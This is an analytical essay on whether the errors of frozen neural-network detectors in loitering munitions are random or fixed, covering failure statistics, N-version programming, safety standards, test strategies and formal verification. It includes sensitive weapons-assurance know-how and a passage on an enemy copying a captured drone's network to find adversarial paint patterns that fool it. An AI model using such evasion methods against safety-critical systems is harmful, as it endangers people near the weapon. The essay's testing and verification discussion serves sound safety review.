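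Bickford Smith and colleagues prefer to start from the decision and measure uncertainty by the loss a person expects even after choosing the best action. Suppose an operator thinks a vehicle is equally likely to be a tank or a bus. On an arbitrary scale, hitting a bus is a loss of 100 and letting a tank go is a loss of 1. The expected loss is 50 from firing and 0.5 from holding fire, so the operator should hold, and the remaining uncertainty is 0.5. If both mistakes were losses of 10, the same beliefs would give an uncertainty of 5. This measure is useful because it shows how much a closer look would be worth, but it is only as accurate as the operator's beliefs, so Bickford Smith and colleagues insist on checking models against outside evidence.

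### The objection that a tossed coin is deterministic too

A coin follows the laws of mechanics, so someone who knew its exact speed and spin and every movement of the air could calculate how it would land. *Aleatoric Uncertainty Is A Skill Issue*, a half-joking forum post, extends this argument to dice, turbulent air and the thermal noise in sensors. The idea also has serious supporters. A National Academies review of guidance on earthquake risk quotes the view, associated with the statisticians Bruno de Finetti and Morris DeGroot, that conceptually all uncertainty stems from lack of knowledge. If so, uncertainty about the coin and uncertainty about the frozen detector are of the same kind, and it seems meaningless to attribute one to chance and the other to ignorance.

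The objection is probably right about coins but weaker for cameras, where some of the noise comes from the irregular arrival of light particles, which standard physics treats as truly random. The distinction between chance and ignorance can still hold if everything is deterministic, because it also describes what people are able to predict. Zhou and colleagues note that a deterministic system could in theory become almost perfectly predictable with enough data and time, though finding a perfect predictor is intractable in practice. No available measurement makes a coin in someone's hand nearly that predictable, but running a copy of a frozen detector on a saved image gives the detector's answer in a fraction of a second.

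An image is a finite list of numbers, so a tester can save it, replay the error, and change one thing at a time to find the cause. After retraining, the tester can run the same image again to see whether the error has gone. Success shows only that the developers have fixed that image. Alcorn and colleagues found that their retrained classifier still failed on other objects. A coin toss can't be replayed, because nobody recorded the exact motion of the thumb. A gunner whose shell lands wide can't repeat the shot either, and can reduce the scatter only by improving the gun or the ammunition.

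An enemy who captures one drone and copies its network can use the same methods to search in private for a paint pattern that the detector gets wrong. The pattern may then work against every drone with the same weights, at least from many angles, as the printed turtle did. The enemy would then know about an error that the drone's owner does not. By contrast, nobody can choose which shell in a salvo will land wide. This seems the strongest reason to distinguish ignorance from chance, because an owner who attributes the error to chance will expect it to stay rare.

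Whether uncertainty counts as chance or ignorance depends on what can be repeated in practice, and that can change. A machine precise enough to toss a coin the same way every time would make the result repeatable, like the detector's output, so uncertainty about it would count as ignorance. Uncertainty about a weapon's error is closer to chance when the weapon doesn't record its inputs, because an investigator may then be no more able to repeat the error than to repeat a coin toss.

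## Reading a failure rate from a deterministic system

Test reports usually give a weapon's errors as a percentage, which looks the same whether the errors come from chance or from a fixed pattern that nobody has found yet. In a November 2025 article for the Lieber Institute, Charles Trumbull, a law professor and former US State Department adviser, imagines a drone that loiters over an area until it detects an enemy armoured vehicle, then dives into it and explodes. In testing, the drone identifies armoured vehicles with 99% accuracy, but it also mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle.

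Trumbull's description fits two interpretations of that 10%. The errors could be random, so that each time the drone sees a bus, whichever bus it is, there is an independent 10% chance of an attack. Or the errors could be fixed, so that the drone always misreads a certain tenth of buses and conditions and never misreads the rest.

| Situation | If errors are random | If errors are fixed |
|---|---|---|
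| One bus, ten passes with identical inputs | 65% chance of at least one error | 10% chance of ten errors, otherwise none |
| Fifty identical drones receive the same image of a bus | Five errors expected | 10% chance of fifty errors, otherwise none |
| Three copies vote on one image of a bus | The majority is wrong 2.8% of the time | The majority is wrong 10% of the time |
| Two drones attack one tank in turn, with identical inputs | Both miss it one time in 10,000 | Both miss it one time in 100 |

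The 65% is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, the chance of at least one error in ten passes. The 2.8% is the chance that at least two of three copies are wrong, 3p² − 2p³, with p = 0.1. If the errors are fixed by the input, voting doesn't lower the error rate, because all three copies give the same answer.

Both columns average five errors per salvo of fifty drones. With random errors, only about one salvo in 200 would be free of mistakes. With fixed errors, nine salvos in ten would be free of mistakes, and in the other one all fifty drones would attack the bus.

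### How a program without randomness can have a failure rate

A frozen network that has passed the replay test makes fixed errors, but it can still have a failure probability, as ordinary software does. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, point out that a program doesn't wear out and is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. The chance comes from its surroundings, which supply unpredictable inputs, some of which trigger a fault. If each input has a probability p of triggering a fault, the probability of at least one failure in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The same formula applies to reruns in a replay test and gave the 65% for random errors. It also gives 65% for fixed errors if the drone meets ten different buses, drawn at random from the same population as the buses in the test. Random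 and fixed errors have different consequences only when inputs repeat or resemble each other, as they do when a drone circles one bus or a salvo arrives over the same street.

The failure rate therefore depends on the buses as much as on the drone. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) makes the same point about software in general. A program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in, and can vary considerably from one user to another. A test predicts the failure rate in use only if its inputs are statistically representative of those the program will receive.

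Engineers can trust a bridge that has held 40 tonnes to hold 20, because stress increases with load. They can't similarly assume that software that passes a hard test will pass an easier one, because a small change in input can change the output abruptly and failures come from particular combinations of events. A detector that identifies buses correctly in fog may still misidentify one in sunshine.

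A reader also needs to know what the testers counted as one trial. Butler and Finelli note that control software often handles 10 to 100 inputs per second. Trumbull's 10% is a rate per bus. The same rate per video frame would be much more alarming, because if errors were independent, a bus in view for three seconds at ten frames per second would have a 96% chance of producing at least one error. A test report should state whether its rate is per frame, per pass or per vehicle, and how many wrong frames it takes to start an attack.

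### Why most real encounters fall in between

Real passes over the same bus don't give identical inputs, so the drone may misclassify the bus on one pass and classify it correctly on the next. How the errors cluster depends on how the views that cause them are distributed across the buses.

The table shows five ways to get the same 10%, assuming that the view of the bus on each pass is random and independent of the other passes.

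| Buses affected | Share of their views that the drone misreads | At least one error in ten passes | Majority of three passes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 65% | 2.8% |
| One in two | 20% | 45% | 5.2% |
| One in five | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| One in eight | 80% | 12.5% | 11.2% |
| One in ten | 100% | 10% | 10% |

A deterministic network could produce any of these rows. In the top row its errors are indistinguishable from random ones, as long as the passes are independent, and combining several passes helps a lot. It helps less as the errors concentrate on fewer buses. In the fourth row it makes the results slightly worse, because the drone misreads the affected buses from most angles and so the vote comes out wrong.

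Assuming independence makes the vote look more reliable than it is. Three frames taken a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same view, so a vote over them will usually give the same answer as the first frame alone. Three drones approaching from different directions come closer to providing independent views, though they still see the same bus in the same light and weather.

To find out which row applies, testers have to record errors for each bus, not just in total. Suppose they make ten passes over each of 100 buses and count 100 errors. If the bad views are spread evenly across the buses, about 35 buses will show no errors and most of the others will show one or two. If the errors belong to particular buses, ten buses will account for all 100.

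The clustering also makes the 10% estimate less certain. A thousand passes over a thousand different buses would give a 95% margin of error of about two percentage points. If each bus always gives the same answer, a thousand passes over 100 buses are only as informative as one pass over each, and the margin is about six points. A supplier who reports only "1,000 trials" has left out the more important figure, the number of different vehicles.

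### Why separately developed versions fail together

Identical drones have the same weights and therefore the same errors. A developer might try to avoid this by installing three different networks and using the majority answer. Engineers have tried the equivalent with ordinary programs since the late 1970s. In this method, called N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from the same specification, and the system uses the answer that most versions give.

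The expected benefit is enormous, but almost all of it depends on the versions failing independently. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail once in a million runs and are run once per second for an hour. If failures are independent, the chance that the majority fails during that hour is about one in 93 million. Without that assumption, the chance could be anything from zero to about one in 100.

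In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, and reported the results in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million further random cases and compared the answers with those of a 28th program, which they had checked carefully.

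The versions were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 cases. If failures were independent, the individual failure rates would imply only about 127 such cases. In two cases, eight versions failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand afterwards. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically sound, but rounding makes it go wrong in borderline cases. More than one programmer forgot one of the two ways that three points can lie on a straight line. That mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first.

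Knight and Leveson tested only one small application, and they say that N-version programming may still be useful, though less reliable than the theory predicts. The programmers were students, but the one with the most experience of real-time systems also made several of the shared mistakes.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that versions can fail together even if their programmers don't think alike, because some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so another version is more likely to fail on it too. This seems to apply at least as strongly to neural networks. A bus half hidden by trees is hard for any detector, and developers who use the same public photographs will have the same gaps in their training data. Separately trained networks also shared many errors on Szegedy and colleagues' altered images.

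*Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, reports clear evidence that using different versions of a program gives higher reliability than using a single version, but no agreement on how much higher. The question has become more practical again because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes. If one model writes all the versions, there is little reason to expect their mistakes to be independent.

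Testing can expose shared failures when they are common, but it can't rule out rare ones. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure. Testers who then assumed independence would underestimate the voted system's failure rate by a factor of about 300.

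### Random and systematic failures in safety standards

Safety engineers have established terms for this that fit a frozen network better than most of the language in weapons policy. The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting down a chemical plant. *Systematic and random error in systems* (Ladkin, 2018) quotes its definitions. A random hardware failure occurs at a random time because the hardware degrades. A systematic failure is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause" and can be eliminated only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or something similar.

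In Ladkin's summary, random failure in this standard "means that your kit breaks". Every other failure of a safety-related system counts as systematic, including all failures due to software. An ISO technical report, quoted in the IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, describes systematic failures as occurring with probability 1 when certain conditions hold.

If the camera on Trumbull's drone burns out, the failure is a random hardware failure. Replacing the camera fixes it, and records of earlier cameras show roughly how often such failures occur. If the network marks a certain bus as a tank, the failure is systematic. Another drone of the same model would have the same fault, and anyone who recreates the conditions can reproduce it.

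IEC 61508 states that engineers can predict the rate of random hardware failures with reasonable accuracy, but not the rate of systematic failures, because the events that lead to systematic failures are hard to predict. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard still recommends probabilistic testing of software, most strongly at its highest safety level, but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely low failure rates. A 10% error rate is easy to measure, but it is hard to know whether the rate will still be 10% when the system is used somewhere else.

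The American military standard on system safety, MIL-STD-882E, is even more cautious. Its current version, the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), amends the department's *System Safety* (2012). For most hazards, the 2012 text combines the severity of an accident with its probability to assess risk. For software, it states that these two measures are not enough, because the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine and can't be based on historical data.

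It therefore replaces probability with the software's degree of control. The highest of its five categories, "autonomous", covers software that controls hazardous hardware when no person or other system can be relied on to detect a problem and intervene safely. Trumbull's drone would presumably belong there. If the possible outcome is also catastrophic, the software falls into the most demanding class, for which developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code and carry out in-depth safety testing. If they omit any of this, the programme must record the risk as high, and its manager must decide whether to pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of the risk.

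This approach avoids inventing a failure probability, but it works less well for neural networks than for ordinary programs. Reading a detector's code won't reveal its mistake about buses, so the approach has to rely mostly on testing.

### When a measured rate carries over to the field

A failure rate measured in testing is a fair estimate of the rate in the field if the fielded network is the same one, a trial is defined the same way, and the inputs come in roughly the same mix. Tests in which someone searched for errors don't meet the last condition. For example, Alcorn and colleagues turned objects at random, so their results can't show how often the classifier would fail on a road.

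The hand-worked detector shows what a change in the mix can do. It marks a cool 12-metre bus as a target and correctly ignores a cool 6-metre school minibus, which scores −1. If testers try it on 90 minibuses and ten long buses, they will report an error rate of 10%. In a district where 70% of school buses are long, the same detector will be wrong 70% of the time, and in a town with only minibuses it will never be wrong. Testers can correct for this if they know the error rate for each type:

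field rate = sum over types of (share of the type in the field × error rate for the type)

The correction works only for types that somebody has tested. It has no figure to offer for a double-decker.

Even if the rate for buses stays at 10%, the share of attacks that hit buses depends on the mix of vehicles in the area, which a single "accuracy" figure doesn't show. With 100 tanks and ten buses, the drone would attack 99 tanks and one bus on average. With ten tanks and 100 buses, it would attack about ten of each.

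Trumbull suggests sending the drone out at night, when children are unlikely to be on a bus, and keeping it at least 500 feet from schools, where buses are usually parked. These are sensible ways to reduce the harm, and they work whether the errors are random or fixed, because they keep the drone away from occupied buses. But flying at night also changes the images. If the testers measured the 99% and the 10% in daylight, neither figure is known to hold after dark, so the operator would need a night test before relying on either. (If the errors are fixed and testers discover which buses the drone misreads, commanders can also avoid those in particular, which matters for a legal review.)

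Using the weapon can also change the mix of targets. Suppose drones attack 1,000 tanks and miss ten. If misses are random, a second wave should find nearly all of the ten. But if misses are fixed, the second wave will miss all ten again, provided the tanks haven't moved and the light and the drones' approach are the same. The first wave has removed the tanks that the detector recognises, so the detection rate on the survivors is zero.

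A long record without failures is also weaker evidence than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one and a 9% chance of running another 10,000. Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because the common ones turn up first. In one military command and control system, the average time between failures grew less than fourfold while the total running time in testing grew nearly twelvefold. Littlewood and Strigini add that a fix may introduce a new fault, so confidence has to be rebuilt afterwards. Retraining a network can change every weight, so it is unsafe to apply the old version's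 record to the new one.

All of this assumes that nobody is choosing the inputs. If an enemy finds a disguise that the drone misreads and uses it on every tank, the 99% could fall towards zero without any change to the drone. A tester who expects such an enemy should report both the ordinary rate and how many disguises a determined searcher had to try before finding one that worked.

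## Reducing the ignorance by testing and mathematical proof

Developers can use a failure rate to estimate how many errors to expect, but not to identify which inputs cause them. Finding those inputs is much easier when the weights stay fixed. Besides replaying an incident, developers can save every input that caused an error and run them all on each new version, which is called regression testing. People can even prove mathematical statements about a frozen network, because it is a fixed function.

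Testing and proof work only if everyone knows which version of the network is in the weapon. Developers should therefore store each set of weights with its hash, its software and its test results. New weights make a new function, so old findings may not apply to it.

Civil aviation regulators rely on the same property. The FAA describes learned (static) AI as "fixed and deterministic algorithms" (quoted in JDA Solutions, *FAA's ROADMAP for the unknowable AI future*). It also makes "the system designer and AI developer, not the AI itself" responsible for meeting requirements (quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics).

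The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants evidence that a system works safely within a declared operational domain. This includes robustness testing, performance monitoring and configuration control (keeping track of exactly what is installed). According to *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the agency's proposed rules prepare for AI that assists people or works with them. These categories do not include a weapon that acts alone. The same publication describes a second proposal, planned for 2026, that would apply the framework to particular parts of aviation.

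The technical guidance is also unsettled. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for a joint standard on machine learning in aircraft. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), dated June, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) followed in July with a worked case, but it carries a notice that it isn't FAA policy. Weapon reviewers can borrow methods from aviation, but they shouldn't present them as settled practice.

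### Why nobody can test every image

With 8 bits per value, each of the 150,528 values in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels can take 256 levels, so the number of possible images is

256¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ ≈ 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷

If a billion computers had each tested a billion images per second since the Big Bang, they would have tested fewer than 10³⁶ images in total.

Nearly all of these images are static that no camera will ever produce, but a tester who skipped them would still have too many to test. Suppose the tester takes one photograph of a bus and lets each value stay the same or move up or down by one level. That gives up to 3¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ images, or about 10⁷¹⁸²⁰, all of which would look like the same photograph to a person.

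The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Its reasons include models' sensitivity to small changes in input and their complex dependence on the training data, which also make it hard to generalise from any particular test.

### What each kind of test can show

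Since testers can't run everything, they have to choose, and a clean result means something different depending on how they chose.

| Strategy | What the tester does | What a clean result shows | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Draws inputs from a stated mix | Errors are probably rare in that mix | Someone must label every image, and rare errors need very many |
| Scenario-based | Runs chosen situations, such as a bus at dusk | The model handled those situations | Expert time, and field trials or good computer graphics |
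| Worst-case search | Keeps changing an input to push the score towards a wrong answer | This search found no error | Computing time, and access to scores or weights |
| Proof | Checks a whole region by mathematics | The stated region contains no error | Computing time that can grow explosively |

Random testing is the only one of these methods that can support an estimate of the failure rate, but it is a poor way to find rare errors. Scenarios work well for situations that experts already worry about, but don't help with those they never thought of.

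The hand-worked detector shows how a worst-case search can succeed or fail. A cool van five metres long scores −2. Each extra metre raises the score by one, so a search that always moves toward a higher score soon passes seven metres, where the score is zero, and finds the error with long vehicles.

If the search starts from a car 3.5 metres long with a heat of 1, however, small changes in length or heat leave h1 and h2 at zero and the score at exactly −3. The search has no direction to follow, so it stops. The tester then finds no fault, even though the detector marks every vehicle over seven metres as a target. A test report should therefore give the number of starting points and the method the search used to move from them.

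Military guidance supports using several strategies together. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers adversarial testing, automated searches for outliers and boundaries, formal verification, and testing after acceptance. The UK government's *Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* advises testers to try to make a system misbehave, and concludes that if they find no negative evidence at all, "we probably haven't looked hard enough". This is good advice for testing a targeting model, because a test campaign without a single failure is more likely to result from weak testing than from a perfect network.

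Reviewers should also check which rules currently apply. In Britain, the main framework is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). In the United States, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. GAO reports that, as of March 2026, the department planned to revise its weapon testing policies by the end of the year.

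### A proof small enough to do by hand

Formal verification can cover inputs that no test will reach, if someone can state exactly what to prove. The tester first specifies a region of inputs and a required output. For the hand-worked detector, the region might be every vehicle between 4 and 6.5 metres long with a heat between 0 and 3. The required output is "not a target", meaning a score of zero or less.

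The tester then writes down the region, the network and the opposite of the requirement as a list of conditions:

4 ≤ l ≤ 6.5 and 0 ≤ t ≤ 3

h1 = max(0, l − 4)

h2 = max(0, t − 0.5l)

h1 + 2·h2 − 3 > 0

Any length and heat that together satisfy all of these conditions describe a vehicle in the region that the detector marks as a target, which is a counterexample to the requirement. If no such pair exists, the requirement holds throughout the region.

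What remains is to search for a counterexample or show that there is none. A quick estimate doesn't settle it. In this region h1 is at most 2.5 and h2 is at most 1, so the score can't exceed 1.5, but that still leaves room for a positive score. The estimate is too generous because h1 is largest for the longest vehicles and h2 for the shortest. The search therefore splits the problem according to whether the max rule sets h2 to zero:

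If h2 is zero, the score is l − 7, which is at most −0.5.

If h2 is above zero, the score is (l − 4) + 2(t − 0.5l) − 3 = 2t − 7, which is at most −1.

The score is negative either way, so the detector marks none of the infinitely many vehicles in this region as a target. If the tester extends the region to 12 metres, the score in the first case can reach 5, and the search returns a counterexample such as the long bus.

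### Why proofs get hard, and what researchers managed in 2017

Verifying a network with 300 units that apply the max rule could require checking up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. But a method that quickly settled the question for every network would also quickly solve many other problems for which nobody has found a fast general method.

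These networks can do logic. If x and y are each 0 or 1, then 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y) equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Someone can combine units like this into a network that produces a certain output only if its input solves a given logic puzzle. A program that could quickly verify any network could then quickly solve any such puzzle. This is the worst case, and many networks are much easier to verify.

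Katz and colleagues wrote a program that uses this. It lets units temporarily break the max rule, repairs them one by one, and splits a unit into two cases only after repeated repairs. After splitting about 10% of the units, it could often settle the rest without splitting them.

They tried it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its developers had replaced a two-gigabyte table of advice with 45 small networks that took up less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 units in six layers. It takes five numbers, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Earlier testers had run 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not rule out errors in situations between the ones simulated.

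| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the "clear" score stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| In one set of cases with the other aircraft directly ahead, the network never advises "clear" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| If the other aircraft is near and coming from the left, the network advises "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
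| With a large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Timed out |
| With a large vertical separation after "weak left", the network advises "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample found | 11 hours |

The counterexample in the last row confirmed that the network disagreed with the original table, as simulations had also shown, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another property required that "clear" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft was distant and slow. The program found counterexamples to it in 35 networks, but people later decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks favour repeating their previous advice. A counterexample can therefore reveal a badly chosen requirement as well as a bad network.

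### How large a network people can verify now

Researchers compare verification programs in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest, in which three programs settled all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks within the limit of 116 seconds per question. The questions covered all ten of the 2017 properties, including the two on which the earlier program had run out of time.

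Programs can now also handle some much larger networks. In the table, a question counts as settled if the best program for that set either proved the property or found a valid counterexample.

| Network | Inputs covered by each question | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights | Changes to one photograph, affecting from one pixel to all of them | 18 of 18 |
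| A cut-down YOLO object detector for images of 52 by 52 pixels | Bounded changes to one image | 66 of 72 |
| Classifiers of indoor objects | Camera movements of about 0.01 millimetre or 0.00025 degree | 99 of 100 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | Bounded changes to one image | 36 of 45, all by counterexample |
| Classifiers trained to be easy to verify, with hard questions deliberately included | Bounded changes to one image | 38 of 60 |

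The winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the 3,373 questions in the main track. That figure probably overstates the field's abilities, because the participants vote on which sets of questions go into the main track. The table also shows that difficulty depends on more than the number of weights. VGG-16 is about 10,000 times larger than an ACAS Xu network, but each question about it concerns only inputs close to a single photograph.

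Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it then gives more wrong answers. On a standard set of small images, one such classifier labelled 83.5% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the labels for 66.0% of the images would stay correct if every pixel value changed by up to 2 levels out of 255. A version trained to withstand changes of up to 8 levels labelled 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%. A buyer who demands proofs may therefore receive a detector that makes more mistakes in ordinary use.

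Small control models look more promising. One set of questions in the competition concerned safety conditions for simple controllers that take two to six measurements. Each question covered every state within stated limits, not just the states around one example, and three programs settled all 12. Two programs also settled all 80 questions about the stability of a simulated quadcopter. But a second neural network modelled the quadcopter's physics, so the proofs apply to a real quadcopter only as far as that network models its physics correctly.

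### What a proof leaves out

Formal verification suits ACAS Xu because its inputs, such as distance and angle, already have meanings, so anyone can write "near and coming from the left" as a formula that gives a range for each. A targeting model's inputs are pixels, and nobody can write a formula over pixels for "is a tank", which is largely why the weapon needs a neural network.

Researchers usually start from a photograph that a person has labelled and prove that small changes to it won't alter the network's answer. This doesn't prove that the answer is right. If the network identifies a bus in the photograph as a tank, a successful proof means that it will keep doing so when the brightness changes slightly.

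Another approach is to put an image-generating network in front of the one under test. Ladner and colleagues describe networks that take a distance and four numbers controlling the surroundings, and generate a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. The tester can then state a requirement in metres, for example that the estimated distance must be close to the requested one. The best verification programs settled 20 of 21 such questions. But the proofs cover only images that the generating network can produce, and a real road may look different.

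The regions are also very small. The indoor classifiers had to withstand a turn of about 0.00025 degree in either direction, while the classifier in the Alcorn experiment typically failed after a turn of eight to ten degrees. If each proof covered 0.0005 degree, a full circle around one vehicle would take 720,000 proofs, all for the same distance, height and light. Larger regions need fewer proofs, but each proof is harder and more likely to fail because a larger region is more likely to contain a real error.

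Rounding can also undermine a proof. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but a weapon's chip rounds after each step. If a proof shows only that a score never rises above zero, a rounding error of a millionth could still push the score above zero on the chip. Ladner and colleagues had to specify a single software version and processor type for checking counterexamples, and they accept that inputs extremely close to a boundary may still fall on the other side of it on a different system.

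Testers can allow for most rounding differences by proving a stricter requirement. The proof for the hand-worked detector shows that the score never exceeds −0.5, which leaves a wide margin for rounding. For a real network, the margin should be larger than the greatest difference that rounding can cause on the weapon's own chip. Compressing the weights to 8-bit numbers after the proof is a bigger change, so the compressed network needs a new proof.

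Verification programs have bugs like any other software. In the competition's main track, eight of the 13 programs gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once, and an early-stage program called Agate did so 955 times. Checking an important proof with a second, independently written program is a sensible precaution. The organisers hope to eventually require programs to output their proofs in a form that others can check.

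Given these limits, it makes sense to use proofs for requirements that can be stated in numbers. A reviewer might ask for a proof that a steering network never commands more than a certain roll rate, or that a detector's answer for each of 500 important photographs stays the same when brightness changes by one level. The reviewer still has to rely on testing to check the claim that a weapon can tell tanks from buses.

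### Whether people can predict failures by reading the weights

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a network respond to, partly in the hope of predicting its mistakes. Reading the hand-worked detector's weights was enough to predict its bus error without testing it on a bus.

The same approach has occasionally worked on real networks. In 2019, researchers at Google and OpenAI noticed that an image classifier seemed to associate great white sharks with a pattern resembling the stitching on a baseball. They pasted a baseball onto a picture of a grey whale, and the classifier labelled the picture a great white shark.

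More recent work has examined networks in greater detail, but mainly language models. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced some of the steps by which one of the company's models reached its answers, including how it came to invent facts about people whose names it recognised. They estimated that the method gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They mostly explained behaviour that people had already seen, which is useful after an incident but is not the same as predicting the next one.

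There is little sign that weapons testers can do better. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook notes that the weights of learned models generally have no straightforward interpretation in terms of the task. The department's September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems still lists "black box" components as a cause of unknown performance in untested scenarios. It therefore seems unlikely that anyone can yet tell from a detector's weights which vehicles it will get wrong.

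Interpretability can still help testers choose what to test. If researchers find that a detector relies heavily on an object's length, testers should try buses, lorries and trailers before testing more cars. A supplier who claims they can predict failures should write down the predictions before anyone runs the images through the detector, so that testers can compare them with the results of an ordinary search that took the same time.

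## Checking policy texts that call machine learning random or probabilistic

Most people who write rules about weapons never see a replay test. They read that machine learning is "unpredictable", "probabilistic" or "stochastic" and have to work out what the writer meant. Someone who takes "unpredictable" to mean "random" may ask testers to repeat the same trial a thousand times, when they should be testing the system on a thousand different vehicles.

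### Four questions for a sentence

| Question | Possible answers | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Which component? | The network, the sensor, the whole weapon, the training process | A random training process can produce a deterministic detector |
| What varies? | The output for one input, the output from one input to another, the effects of an attack | A detector ought to give different outputs for different inputs, but different outputs for one input mean that something is random or that the internal state has changed |
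| For whom is it unpredictable? | The developer, the tester, the commander | A tester with a copy of the network can find out things that a commander can't |
| Would a replay reproduce it? | Yes, no, or impossible to tell | If it would, the network didn't act by chance |

If the sentence alone doesn't answer a question, the sentences around it may, and so may any source the writer cites.

The Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2022) described machine learning software, including the kind that recognises images, as "brittle", and warned that in real situations it "can fail in unpredictable ways". The warning is about how the image recognition software's failures vary between real situations, which give it different inputs. The Movement doesn't specify who can't predict the failures, but presumably means the people who build and use the system. Nothing in the passage suggests that the software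 would give a different answer if it processed the same saved image twice.

The next sentence in the Movement's text supports this reading. It warns that opponents can manipulate these systems, and manipulation is much easier if the errors repeat. The sentence about brittleness is therefore accurate for frozen networks, although a hurried reader could mistake it for a claim about chance.

Some policy texts describe the effects of an attack as unpredictable, rather than the network's output. For example, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is concerned that increasingly complex AI in autonomous weapons can worsen "the unpredictability of effects". Those effects depend on who is in the street as well as on what the detector outputs. A replay could reproduce the detector's output but not who was in the street, so the ICRC's sentence doesn't establish whether the detector is random.

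### The same situation and the same input

The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* (2019) compares existing air-defence weapons, which generally use simple rule-based software, with possible future weapons that use learned target recognition. It says the learned software would bring "a new dimension of unpredictability". This could mean that the software behaves randomly or that people don't know enough to predict its behaviour. A later passage on technical limitations explains the unpredictability but mixes the two meanings.

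The ICRC passage first describes limits on what people know about machine learning systems. These systems "build their own rules" from data, which makes them harder to predict than pre-programmed ones, and developers find it difficult to know what a system has learned. The ICRC then adds that the same system "may respond differently even when exposed to the same situation".

This is true if "the same situation" means the same bus on the same road, because the camera never produces exactly the same numbers twice. But if the phrase means the same input, the claim is false for a frozen detector that has passed a replay test. A careful reader will probably read it the second way, because two sentences earlier the ICRC explained "a given situation" as one "with specific inputs".

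Learning during use doesn't justify the ICRC's claim about different responses to the same situation. The ICRC says that these problems get worse when a system continues to learn after deployment, so it must have meant the claim to cover systems that have stopped learning as well. It cites a collection of anecdotes about digital evolution, in which programs found solutions that surprised their developers. The anecdotes support what the same sentence says about "unforeseen solutions", but not the claim about different responses.

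The ICRC could fairly reply that it was writing about machine learning in general, including decision-support systems, and that some of these systems do give different outputs for the same input, such as a language model that samples its words. But that variation comes from the random sampling, whereas the ICRC attributes it to the system having built its own rules.

The paper is clearer elsewhere. It separates predictability, which concerns how a weapon functions and the effects of its use, from reliability, which concerns how likely it is to fail. Its examples of mistakes are a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle and a 3D-printed baseball that it labelled an espresso. Researchers had designed these objects to fool the classifier from many angles, so the errors were not random.

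### Randomness that ends with training

A more precise text can also mislead if someone quotes only part of it. *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (Cooper, Frankle and De Sa, 2022) defines terms for lawyers. It defines a process as non-deterministic if "supplying the same inputs can produce different outputs", and as also stochastic if people can reason about its outcomes using probability theory. Stochastic processes are therefore only one kind of non-deterministic process.

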